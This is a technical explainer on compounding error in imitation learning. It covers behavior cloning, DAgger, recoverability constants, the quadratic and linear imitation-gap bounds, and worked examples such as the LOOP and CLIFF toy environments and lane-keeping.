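# How recoverability and environment structure affect compounding error in imitation learning

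## What happens after a cloned policy makes its first mistake?

Imitation learning methods train a controller from demonstrations. An expert, either a person or an existing program, performs a task a number of times, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. This suits tasks that are easier for people to demonstrate than to describe with a numerical reward, such as driving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a modified Chevy van after less than five minutes of training on a human driver's responses to the road.

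Every cloned policy sometimes departs from what its expert would do. After a wrong action, it may recover within a second or two, or it may fail at the rest of the task. Which of these happens determines how fast error grows as tasks get longer.

### A car that has to stay in its lane

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a cost or reward at each step. In a highway driving example, the state is the car's distance from the middle of the lane and the direction it points. The driver can steer left, steer right or hold straight, and the transition probabilities cover factors the driver does not control, such as wind. The cost of a step is 1 if the car ends it outside the lane and 0 otherwise. The horizon, T, is the number of steps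 in an episode. A ten-minute drive with five steering decisions a second has a horizon of 3,000.

Let π be a policy and π* the expert's policy, here that of a competent human driver. The expert need not be optimal, because the aim is only to do about as well as the expert. For simplicity, we assume the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

Behavior cloning is the most direct way to learn from such a driver. The researcher collects n demonstrations, each a list of T states with the action the expert took in each, and treats every state-action pair as a labelled example. A supervised learning algorithm then searches a class of candidate policies, Π, for the one that disagrees least often with the recorded actions, and this policy is the clone. The algorithm never uses the costs, and the clone does not drive until training is over.

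### Two distributions of states, two error rates

Supervised learning normally assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. This is reasonable for an image classifier, since mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next, but a cloned policy's actions influence the states in which it must later act. Ross and Bagnell (2010) built their analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* on this point.

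Suppose the human driver never strayed more than 20 centimeters from the middle of the lane. The clone then steers to the right when the driver would have gone straight, and the car ends up 40 centimeters off center. No demonstration covers that position, so the clone has to extrapolate its next action. If it extrapolates badly, the car moves further out, where the demonstrations are even less of a guide. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call this mismatch between the demonstrated states and the states the clone reaches covariate shift.

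A mistake can also lead to another when the policy receives its own previous action as an input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A human who is braking at one moment is almost always braking at the next, so a clone with this input learns to repeat its previous action. After one mistaken touch of the brake, the clone is more likely to brake again.

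Let d_π be the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over the T steps of an episode. The clone π is trained on states from the expert's distribution, d_π*, but its performance depends on its own distribution, d_π. The per-step error ε is the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, and its value depends on which distribution the states come from. Held-out demonstrations are enough to estimate ε on the expert's states. Estimating it on the clone's own states requires running the clone and asking the expert for the right action in each state it reached. A clone that errs in one of every thousand of the expert's states might err in half of the states it reaches after a mistake, and the demonstrations would not reveal this.

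Self-driving research makes a similar distinction between open-loop tests, which compare a model's planned path with the path a human drove, and closed-loop tests, which put the model in control and score what follows. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, notes that the two kinds of score rank planning systems differently on the nuPlan driving benchmark.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) ran an experiment similar to the lane-keeping example. They trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and counted how often the kart fell off per lap. When all the training data came from laps that a human drove, adding more laps did not reduce the falls. The laps were very similar to one another, and the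 controller learned nothing from them about getting back from the edge. With the same type of controller, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. The controller and its inputs were alike in both conditions, so the difference must come from which states the training data covered.

### What a mistake costs

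Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so J(π) lies between 0 and T. The imitation gap, J(π) − J(π*), is the extra cost of running the clone π instead of the expert π*. Several papers use rewards instead of costs, which only reverses the subtraction.

The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total cost, from now to the end of the episode, of taking action a in state s and following policy π from the next step on. It depends heavily on π. Suppose each step that ends outside the lane has a cost of 1, and steering right at step t puts the car over the line. If the human driver then takes over and needs three more steps to return, two of which still end outside the lane, the total cost of steering right is 3, whereas holding straight would have had a cost of 0. If the clone keeps driving and never returns to the lane, the total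 cost is T − t + 1, the number of steps left including the current one. The recoverability constant u is the largest total cost that one wrong action can lead to when the expert acts from the next step on.

### The quadratic bound

The classic result on behavior cloning comes from Ross and Bagnell. If the clone's per-step error on the expert's states is ε, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

This bound holds in every MDP whose per-step costs lie between 0 and 1. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, concurrent work by Syed and Schapire, gives a short proof. It compares the clone's action with the expert's at each step of an episode that the expert controls. The chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε, by a union bound over the T steps. If there is no disagreement, the clone acts exactly as the expert does and incurs the same cost. Otherwise, its cost can exceed the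 expert's by at most T, so its expected excess cost is at most T²ε.

An informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows why the expected loss can grow with the square of the episode length T. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over all t gives an expected loss close to T²ε/2 when Tε is small. A longer episode increases the loss both because there are more steps at which the first mistake can happen and because there are more steps left to lose when it does.

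The table shows this for ε = 0.001. In the middle column, the car loses the rest of the drive to its first mistake. In the right-hand column, it loses five steps to each mistake and then returns to states the expert visits.

| Horizon T | Expected cost if the clone never returns | Expected cost if each mistake costs five steps (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2 |

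Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the cost in the middle column but only doubles it in the right column. Compounding error refers to cost that grows faster than in proportion to T, as it does in the middle column.

The bound cannot be improved in general without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper in which the clone's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. The clone matches the expert's cost with probability 1 − εT and incurs the maximum cost, T, with probability εT. This would happen if all the clone's errors fell on the first step, since an average error rate of ε over T steps allows an error probability of εT on a single step. They also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a predictor learns to guess the next item from the correct previous item but at test time has only its own previous guess. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the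 formula for this case gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every guess started from a correct item.

Spencer and colleagues state the bound with ε measured on the learner's own states. That version is true but much less informative, because ε then already includes any compounding. The clone makes Tε mistakes on its own states by definition, and only the penalty for each mistake is left to determine. The bound also depends on the scale of the penalties. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lets the total payoff of an episode range from 0 to R, and the bound becomes RTε up to a constant factor. If the car is penalized 1 for every step outside the lane, R equals T and the bound grows quadratically with T. If it is penalized 1 only once, for ever leaving the lane, R is 1 and the bound for the same clone on the same road grows linearly. The figures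 here assume the per-step penalty.

The bound is also often too loose to be useful. On the ten-minute drive with T = 3,000, an error rate of one in a thousand gives T²ε = 9,000, three times the maximum possible loss.

Most of that looseness comes from the fact that T²ε depends only on the horizon and the error rate, not on the environment. A highway with a wide paved shoulder and a mountain road with an unguarded drop get the same bound, although a driver can return from the shoulder and cannot return from the drop. Some environments are as bad as the worst case, but many are milder. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning does very well on commonly used benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding that troubles real robots. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a cloned driver in the CARLA simulator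 that left its lane, steered back and resumed its route, although its training data contained no demonstrations of recovery. The observation is qualitative and the paper claims no mechanism for it, but in this case the first mistake did not ruin the rest of the drive.

### Two meanings of "grows with the horizon"

So far we have held ε fixed and looked at how the gap changes as T increases. We can also fix the number of demonstrations, n, and look at how the gap changes as both the demonstrations and the task get longer. Papers use "horizon dependence" for both, but the gap can change differently in the two cases, even in the same environment.

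When the number of demonstrations n is fixed instead of ε, ε depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about the expert. Foster and colleagues give the standard argument that, with high probability, cloning from n demonstrations reaches an error on the expert's states of the order of log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This error does not depend on T, even though longer demonstrations contain more labelled examples, because the examples within one demonstration depend on one another. If the demonstrations differ mainly in the weather, another hour of driving in sunshine doesn't show how the expert handles rain. Putting this error into the T²ε bound gives a gap of the order of T² log|Π|/n. Rajaraman and colleagues reach a similar result for an MDP with a finite number of states |S|, where the clone's error is of the order of |S|/n and the gap is of the order of |S|T²/n.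 They also prove that in the worst case no learner can do better, even one that may query the expert while it acts.

The two meanings, which have seemed to agree on T² so far, give different results on Ross and Bagnell's own example. There, a policy with error ε on the expert's states has a gap that grows with T²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning has a gap of exactly zero after a single demonstration. Both results are correct because the first describes how much a policy with error ε can lose, and cloning never produces that policy, since it learns the expert's behavior completely from one demonstration. Foster and colleagues prove that, for some combinations of policy class and training loss, the gap at a fixed n grows only linearly with T in any MDP, including those where a single mistake loses all later reward.

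Training one clone and testing it on longer and longer drives measures, at least roughly, how total error grows with drive length when per-step error is fixed. Retraining the clone for each drive length on the same number of demonstrations instead holds the amount of data fixed. Linear growth in the second experiment is not evidence that the car can return to its lane after a mistake.

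## How is the cost of one mistake measured?

The same wrong turn of the wheel can do little harm on one road and great harm on another. The recoverability constant u measures this harm as the largest total cost that one wrong action can add when the expert acts from the next step on. The previous section's description of u left out one step, which is to subtract the cost the expert would have incurred anyway. For example, suppose each step outside the lane costs 1. If roadworks push all traffic out of the lane for the next ten steps, and a wrong turn keeps the car out for twelve, the mistake costs 2, not 12.

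### The exact definition

Ross and colleagues define u through the expert's action-value, written here as Q_t^π*(s, a) with a subscript for the step t, because the same swerve can do more damage with 2,000 steps left than with two. The excess cost of taking action a in state s at step t is

A_t(s, a) = Q_t^π*(s, a) − Q_t^π*(s, π*(s)).

The excess cost of the expert's own action is zero. The expert acts from step t + 1 in both terms, so they differ only because of the action at step t. The constant u is the largest value of A_t(s, a) over all actions a, steps t, and states s that the learner can reach at step t.

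### From one mistake to a whole episode

An episode can contain many mistakes, and u describes only one. Ross and colleagues get from one to many with a series of hybrid policies. Let h_t be the policy under which the learner π acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then h_0 is the expert, h_T is the learner, and

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_t (J(h_t) − J(h_{t−1})), with t running from 1 to T.

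Every hybrid between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum equals the difference on the left-hand side.

Now take a single term, say t = 40. Under both h_40 and h_39 the learner drives for the first 39 steps, so the costs up to that point are equal, and so is the distribution of positions at step 40. At step 40 the learner acts under h_40 and the expert acts under h_39. From step 41 on, the expert drives under both. The whole difference in cost is therefore the excess cost of the learner's action at step 40, averaged over the positions to which the learner's own driving has led. Writing d_π,t for the distribution of the learner's states at step t, this gives

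J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_t E(A_t(s, π(s))), with s drawn from d_π,t.

This equation is the performance difference lemma, for which *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) cites Kakade and Langford (2002), among others. It is exact and does not yet involve u.

The bound takes two more lines. Where the learner picks the expert's action, the excess cost is zero, and where it picks any other action, the excess cost is at most u. Each term in the sum is therefore at most u times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at step t. Adding up these probabilities over the episode gives Tε, where ε is the learner's average per-step error, so

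J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

On the ten-minute drive with T = 3,000, a driver who can correct any mistake with three extra steps outside the lane has u = 3. A learner with an ε of 0.001 is then outside the lane for at most nine extra steps. The quadratic bound, with 0.001 in place of ε, allowed 9,000.

However, the two bounds measure ε on different states. In the uTε bound, ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, because the lemma's state at step t is one the learner reached by its own actions. In the T²ε bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states. A low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore enough to apply the quadratic bound, but not the linear one.

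The training data has to include the learner's own states for the error on those states to be small. Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell proposed before DAgger, includes them by training a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 40 learns from the expert's labels on the states that the policies for steps 1 to 39 lead to, so its training error is also its error when it drives. A 3,000-step drive would need 3,000 policies, so Ross and colleagues replaced them with a single policy that DAgger trains on data from all the steps. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that the uTε bound doesn't determine how small ε can become for a given amount of interaction with the expert.

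### LOOP and CLIFF

Swamy and colleagues use two very small MDPs to show the extremes of u.

LOOP has two states, s1 and s2. In both, action a1 stays put and action a2 moves to the other state. Each step that ends in s2 costs 1 and each step that ends in s1 is free, so the expert plays a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. If the learner wrongly plays a2 in s1, that step costs 1, but the expert then takes over and returns to s1 on the next step, so there is no further cost. A wrong action in s2 also adds exactly 1 to the total cost. LOOP therefore has u = 1, whatever the horizon.

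In CLIFF, the expert moves along an edge and never plays a2, which leads over the edge into s_x, an absorbing state that no action can leave. Playing a2 has a cost of 1, and so does every step in s_x. If the learner plays a2 on the first step, its cost is 1 for that action plus 1 for each of the remaining T − 1 steps. The expert can't leave s_x either, so the total is T even if the expert takes over after the first step, which gives u = T.

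Many environments lie between these extremes. Spencer and colleagues describe one in which the expert needs k steps to recover, so u is about k and the bound for a learner trained with DAgger is on the order of kTε. When ε on the learner's own states stays fixed, the bound grows quadratically in T only if u grows with T.

We compare the same clone in both MDPs, with T = 100 and an error probability of 0.001 at each step in any state the expert visits. In LOOP, no demonstration covers s2, and we assume the clone always picks the wrong action there. In CLIFF, we assume it copies the expert in s_x, where its actions don't matter.

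| | LOOP | CLIFF |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability constant u | 1 | 100 |
| Expected number of mistakes in an episode | 4.9 | 0.095 |
| Per-step error ε on the clone's own states | 0.049 | 0.00095 |
| Average excess cost of a mistake | 1 | 51 |
| Expected total excess cost | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The bound uTε | 4.9 | 9.5 |

The clone does equally badly in LOOP, where it makes many low-cost mistakes, and in CLIFF, where it makes one high-cost mistake in about a tenth of episodes. The bound is exact in LOOP because every mistake costs u. In CLIFF it is about double the true value, because u is the cost of a fall at step 1 and later falls cost less. A fall at step 90, for example, costs only 11.

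LOOP also shows why it matters which states ε is measured on. The clone's error on states the expert visits is 0.001 at any horizon, but its error on states it visits itself rises from 0.049 at T = 100 to 0.094 at T = 200. The total cost therefore nearly quadruples when T doubles, even though u stays at 1.

### The same gap, computed from the expert's states

The hybrid policies can also switch in the opposite order, with the expert acting first and the learner taking over afterwards. The same cancellation then produces the learner-Q form of the lemma, which Swamy and colleagues use alongside the expert-Q form above:

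J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_t E(Q_t^π(s, π(s)) − Q_t^π(s, π*(s))), with s drawn from d_π*,t.

The states now come from the expert's distribution, so held-out demonstrations can estimate the matching ε. But the learner acts after the mistake, so the excess cost can be as large as T even where the expert would recover at once. Bounding the excess cost of each mistake by T gives the T²ε bound again. Learner recoverability is the largest excess cost of one mistake when the learner acts afterward. It corresponds to u, which is defined with the expert acting afterward.

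Both forms must give the same total, which is 4.9 for a 100-step episode of LOOP. With the expert's Q, the clone makes 4.9 mistakes on average, and each costs 1. With the learner's Q, only mistakes in states the expert visits count. The clone makes 0.1 of those on average, and each costs an average of 49 because the clone then stays in s2 until the end.

Demonstrations provide the states in the learner-Q form but do not show what the clone does after a mistake, so on their own they cannot usefully bound its excess cost.

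Spencer and colleagues use reweighting to bound the gap in terms of the expert's Q and the learner's error ε on the expert's states. If no state is more than C times as likely under the learner as under the expert, the gap is at most TCuε. The expert never visits s2 in the version of LOOP above, so no finite C exists. Now suppose a gust of wind puts the expert in s2 with probability 1/50 at every step, so that the demonstrations contain examples of how to get back. The learner's probability of being in s2 is at most 1, so C is at most 50. The bound is then 50Tε, which improves on T²ε only for episodes longer than 50 steps.

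### Several definitions under one name

Later papers kept the idea of Ross and colleagues but changed its details, and often its symbol. The table lists the main versions.

| Source | Which excess costs count | States covered | Scale of rewards or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, u | Positive only | Those the learner can reach | 0 to 1 per step |
| Rajaraman and colleagues (2021), µ | Positive only | All | 0 to 1 per step |
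| Swamy and colleagues, H | Positive and negative, for every Q-function in a class | All | −1 to 1 per step |
| Foster and colleagues, µ | Positive only | All | 0 to R for the whole episode |
| Foster and colleagues, signed µ̃ | Positive and negative | All | 0 to R for the whole episode |

The expert need not be optimal, so a wrong action can turn out better than the expert's. For example, if a human driver always takes the slow road into town, the clone could take a wrong turn that is a shortcut. The excess cost of that mistake is negative. Negative excess costs only lower the total, so the uTε bound needs only a one-sided definition, which limits how high the excess cost can be.

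The two-sided version matters when the expert chooses at random between several actions, because some of its choices are then better than its own average and some are worse. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case that depends on the variance of those differences over an episode, which is at most µ̃²T. They leave open whether the smaller, one-sided µ could replace µ̃. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification (2022)* also uses a two-sided definition, but its analysis would work with a one-sided definition at a slightly worse rate.

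Swamy and colleagues make the larger change. An imitation learner never sees the true reward, so they want a guarantee that covers every reward function in some class. Their constant, H, therefore depends on both the expert and a class of Q-functions. On the highway, a driver can correct a small drift with little loss of reward if the only reward is for staying in the lane. But if the class also includes a reward of 1 for each step on which the car has no scratches, one brush against the barrier loses that reward for the rest of the drive, however skilled the driver is. H is then close to T, even though the road and the driver are the same. They also assume that the class contains the negative of each of its functions, so a one-sided bound is also two-sided.

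They describe H as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. The condition they give for this is that taking any action and then following the expert for H − 1 steps leads to the same distribution of states as following the expert for all H steps. Only those H steps can then differ in cost, so if each step costs between 0 and 1, the excess cost is at most H. Ross and colleagues have a looser version for experts under whom the effect of the starting state fades gradually, which the next section covers.

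The recoverability constant u also depends on the scale of the costs. If we divide all costs by T, so that a whole episode costs at most 1, u becomes 1/T for LOOP and 1 for CLIFF. A u of 1 can therefore describe the mildest environment or the harshest, depending on the scale. When comparing papers, it is safer to divide u by the largest possible total cost, which gives 1/T for LOOP and 1 for CLIFF on either scale.

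Spencer and colleagues use a different condition, "one-step recoverability", in their analysis of the FAIL algorithm. It requires that from any distribution of states, some policy can bring the distribution close to the expert's in a single step. A car 40 centimeters off center cannot recover in one step of a fifth of a second, although a human driver might need only a few steps and u might be 3. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is often very strong.

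All these constants treat an action as either right or wrong. That works for a choice between left, right and straight, but they also count a steering angle as wrong if it differs from the expert's by a hundredth of a degree. For continuous actions like steering, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient condition, that the expert's Q changes by at most µ per unit of distance between two actions.

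### The constant depends on the cost

Some analyses replace the task's cost with a cost of 1 whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's, and 0 otherwise. One wrong action then costs 1, and if the expert takes over afterwards it adds no further cost, because it never disagrees with itself. So u is at most 1 in every environment, and the bound becomes Tε, the expected number of disagreements.

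This cost suits some tasks. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word one letter at a time. If the aim is to get as many letters right as possible, each wrong letter costs 1 and the constant describes the task well.

Counting disagreements with the expert hides the damage from the fall in CLIFF. The clone in the table disagrees with the expert 0.095 times per episode on average, compared with 4.9 times in LOOP, so it appears to be about fifty times better, but its actual losses are the same. Spencer and colleagues recommend the rate of disagreement on the learner's own states as a standard measure for imitation benchmarks. That measure would detect the compounding in LOOP but miss nearly all of the damage in CLIFF. They also note that when the environment defines the cost, recoverability becomes a fundamental requirement, because an early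 mistake can lead onto a branch where even the best later actions earn little.

Counting each fall only once has a similar effect. If CLIFF assigns cost 1 to playing a2 at the edge and cost 0 to time spent in s_x, then u drops from T to 1, even though the learner still cannot leave s_x. This is because u measures the cost of a mistake, which depends only partly on whether the expert can return to familiar states. For example, a driver who takes the wrong exit onto an equally good parallel road may lose nothing, even if they never return to the demonstrated road.

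### What if the worst state is one that nobody visits?

Because u is a maximum, a single terrible state can determine it. If a highway has a guardrail everywhere except at one gap above a drop, a wrong action at the gap can ruin the rest of the drive, so u is about T even if every other mistake adds almost no cost. Definitions that cover all states include the gap even if neither the expert nor the learner ever takes that road. The definition of Ross and colleagues excludes states the learner cannot reach, but a state the learner reaches once in a billion drives still counts in full, as does an action the learner would never choose there.

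The performance difference lemma has none of these problems before u enters it. It weights each excess cost by how often the learner reaches the state and takes the action. Let ū be the average excess cost of the mistakes that the learner actually makes. Since agreeing with the expert adds nothing to the sum, the lemma becomes

J(π) − J(π*) = ūTε,

with ε again on the learner's own states. Foster and colleagues write the gap in an equivalent way, as the expected sum of the excess costs along the learner's own trajectory.

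A bound based on the worst mistake can be much larger than one based on the average mistake. Suppose a learner makes 30 mistakes on a drive of 3,000 steps, so ε is 0.01. An ordinary mistake costs at most 3, but one mistake in 10,000 happens at the gap and costs up to 3,000. The bound uTε is then 90,000, 30 times the most any drive can cost. The average cost of a mistake, ū, is at most 3.3, so the learner's true extra cost over the expert is at most 99.

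The drawback is that ū depends on the learner. If the constant u covers all states, it depends only on the environment, the expert and the cost, so it holds for every policy and can support a guarantee before training starts. The average ū exists only once there is a policy to run, and it changes whenever the policy does, including after each round of DAgger. A new clone that makes fewer mistakes but tends to make them near the gap will have a smaller ε and a much larger ū.

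The cost of one mistake is harder to estimate than an error rate. The researcher has to run the learner until it makes a mistake, let the expert finish the episode, and compare the result with what would have happened if the expert had taken over one step earlier. This requires a way to restart from the same state, such as a simulator, and knowledge of the task's cost function, which imitation learning normally doesn't need.

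## When does a cloned policy drift back to familiar states?

The harm a mistake does depends largely on how long its effects last. The clone in LOOP never got back to s1, but most clones can recover from at least some mistakes. A car that has drifted 40 centimeters from the middle of the lane may well be back a few seconds later. A two-state model shows how much difference recovery makes.

### Leaving and returning

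The car is on track when it is in a state the expert visits, and off track otherwise. At each step, an on-track clone leaves the track with probability ε, its per-step error on the expert's states, and an off-track clone returns with probability ρ. Each step that ends off track adds a penalty of 1, and the expert never leaves the track, so the imitation gap equals the expected number of the clone's steps that end off track.

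Let p_t be the probability that the car is off track after t steps, with p_0 = 0. Either the car was on track and left, or it was off track and failed to return, so

p_t = (1 − p_{t−1})ε + p_{t−1}(1 − ρ) = ε + (1 − ε − ρ)p_{t−1}.

Writing λ for 1 − ε − ρ, the solution is p_t = (1 − λ^t)ε/(ε + ρ). Summing over the T steps gives the expected number of steps off track:

N(T) = ε/(ε + ρ) × (T − λ(1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ)).

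The table gives N(T) for ε = 0.001.

| Horizon T | No return (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 83 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 901 | 99 |

In a ten-step episode the return probability ρ hardly matters, because a car that leaves has little time to come back. While T is well below 1/ρ, all three clones lose about εT²/2 steps, so the loss grows quadratically. Once T is well above 1/ρ, there are about εT departures of about 1/ρ steps each, so the loss is about εT/ρ and grows linearly. With ρ = 0.1 the change comes at around ten steps, or two seconds at five steering decisions a second. Increasing T from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the loss by 11 for this clone, compared with 75 for the clone that never returns.

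A clone that never returns to the track can be off it for at most T steps, so its loss also stops compounding eventually. Once εT is large, it has left the track in nearly every episode, and its loss approaches T − 1/ε, rising by one for each extra step. Linear growth over long horizons can therefore mean either that the clone recovers or that it almost always leaves the track and stays off. The size of the loss distinguishes the two cases. At T = 10,000, the clone with ρ = 0.1 is off track for 1% of the drive, and the clone with ρ = 0 is off track for 90%.

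Ross and colleagues quote a sequence-prediction formula from Kääriäinen that equals N(T) with ρ = ε. At each step, the predictor it describes has the same chance of returning to the correct sequence as of leaving it, so over a long sequence it is wrong about half the time.

A single return rate ρ is a simplification, because a car may return easily from 40 centimeters off center but hardly ever from two meters. The time off track can then be far longer than one would estimate from the return rate just after a mistake.

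### Learner recoverability

The return probability ρ depends on the clone and the environment, not on how well the expert recovers, so we cannot infer it from the constant u. The relevant quantity is learner recoverability, the largest excess cost of one mistake when the learner keeps acting afterward.

In the two-state model, we can compute the effect of a mistake by comparing two cars at the same step, one on the track and one that has just left it. The clone drives both from then on. The difference between their probabilities of being off track starts at 1 and is multiplied by λ at each step, so a mistake with m steps left (counting the current one) adds (1 − λ^m)/(1 − λ) expected steps off track. This is never more than 1/(ε + ρ). For ρ = 0.1 the limit is 9.9 steps, whatever the horizon. For ρ = 0 it is 1,000 steps, and in any episode much shorter than that, the mistake adds nearly as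 many steps off track as there are steps left.

Let u_π stand for the learner recoverability of a policy π. The learner-Q form of the performance difference lemma gives

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ u_π Tε,

with ε on the expert's states. This is a linear bound only if u_π stays fixed as T grows.

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng et al., 2017) derives both versions of the bound for a one-fifth-scale car that drives itself around a dirt track. Because steering and throttle are continuous, the bounds use the rate at which the Q-function changes with the action instead of the cost of a wrong action. The paper's definition of an expert requires that this rate not grow with T when the expert drives after the mistake. The clone doesn't have to meet this requirement, so the bound for behavior cloning is still quadratic in the worst case.

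### How fast a chain forgets

A driving mistake does little harm if the car's position soon stops depending on whether the mistake happened.

Once a policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. The total variation distance between two distributions over states is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common. The chain's contraction factor, κ, is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. One step of the chain multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most κ. Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, calls κ the ergodicity coefficient. In the two-state model, the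 clone is off track after one step with probability ε if it started on track and 1 − ρ if it started off track, so κ = 1 − ε − ρ, the λ of the formula above.

Suppose that the expert's chain has a contraction factor κ below 1, and that the learner takes a wrong action at step t. The cost of step t itself can differ by at most 1 from what the expert's action would have cost. At step t + 1 the distribution of states with the mistake and the distribution without it are at most 1 apart. The expert acts from there on in both cases, so after k more steps the distance is at most κ^k. No step costs less than 0 or more than 1, which means that the expected costs k steps later also differ by at most κ^k. Adding these up,

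u ≤ 1 + (1 + κ + κ² + …) ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − κ).

At any horizon, u is at most 1 + 1/(1 − κ), which is 3 when κ is 0.5 and 11 when κ is 0.9. The bound uTε then limits the gap to Tε(1 + 1/(1 − κ)) when ε is the error on the learner's own states.

Ross and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they write that u is of the order of 1/(1 − exp(−δ)) if the expert's chain is α-mixing with exponential decay rate δ. This is the bound above with exp(−δ) in place of κ. But α-mixing usually describes how quickly events in a chain's own history become independent of one another, and it gives little weight to states the chain rarely visits. The expert in CLIFF walks along the edge forever, so its own history satisfies any α-mixing condition. But the same expert never returns from the bottom of the cliff, so u = T. The contraction factor avoids this problem because it compares all pairs of starting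 states, including s_x, and in CLIFF it is 1 for the expert.

One step is often too short for different starting states to lead to the same next state. A car in the middle of the lane and a car 40 centimeters off center cannot be in the same place a fifth of a second later, so κ can be 1 even for an excellent driver. We can avoid this problem by looking m steps ahead. If κ_m is the contraction factor over m steps, the same argument gives u ≤ 1 + m/(1 − κ_m). If an expert brings the car to the same positions after three steps, wherever it started, then κ_3 = 0 and u is at most 4. This is the recovery condition of Swamy and colleagues, with the wrong action counted as the first of four steps.

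The choice of m can change the result a great deal. In one of the three-state chains that Mitrophanov takes from models of ion channels, κ is about 0.999 and the constant 1/(1 − κ) is 1,000, while his estimate from the chain's eigenvalues is about 188. In another, moving 0.012 of probability from one entry of a single row to another raises the constant from 35 to 61, so a small change in behavior in one state can greatly weaken the guarantee.

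*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the chain is within 0.25 of its long-run distribution from any start. It proves that the sum of the distances to the long-run distribution over all later steps is at most twice the mixing time. The state reached after a mistake and the state reached without it are two such starts, so u is at most 1 plus four times the expert's mixing time. The paper's algorithm suits this bound because it optimizes agreement with the demonstrations on states that the learner itself reaches. It gives the learner a reward of 1 whenever its state and action match a pair in the demonstrations, then runs reinforcement learning.

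### Whose chain, and whose states?

Behavior cloning makes ε small only on the expert's states, so it needs the learner-Q form of the lemma. The argument above still works there if the clone's chain contracts. A wrong action again changes the cost of its own step by at most 1, and every later difference shrinks by the clone's κ. Learner recoverability is therefore at most 1 + 1/(1 − κ), and

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Tε(1 + 1/(1 − κ)),

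with ε on the expert's states. In the two-state model with ρ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 10.9 steps and the true gap is 9.8. Most of the difference comes from the leading 1, which allows for a cost attached to the wrong action itself, and the model has no such cost.

The two formulas look the same on paper, but they need different things.

| Whose chain must contract | Whose states ε must be measured on | What the researcher needs |
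|---|---|---|
| The expert's | The learner's own | Expert labels for states the learner reaches |
| The clone's | The expert's | Demonstrations for ε, and test runs of the clone for κ |

Mixing up the rows gives wrong answers. The expert in LOOP is in s1 one step after any mistake, so its κ is 0. If we combine that κ with the clone's error of 0.001 on the expert's states, the formula gives a gap of at most 2 steps at T = 1,000, but the actual gap is 368 steps.

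Expert labels can be the harder requirement to meet in practice. Pan and colleagues point out that a human driving off road relies on instant feedback from the car, which a person labeling still frames one at a time does not have. They instead used a planning program with expensive sensors as their expert.

Mitrophanov gives a more general form of the same pairing, writing the difference between two chains after n steps as a sum over earlier steps. Each term takes the disagreement between the chains at one step, averages it over the states of the perturbed chain, and passes the result through the remaining steps of the unperturbed chain. If the perturbed chain is the clone's, the disagreements are averaged over the clone's states, and the expert's chain determines how quickly their effect fades. Swapping the chains swaps these roles. His final bound replaces the average with the largest disagreement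 in any state, which makes it much less useful for cloning, because a clone may be badly wrong in states that no demonstration covers.

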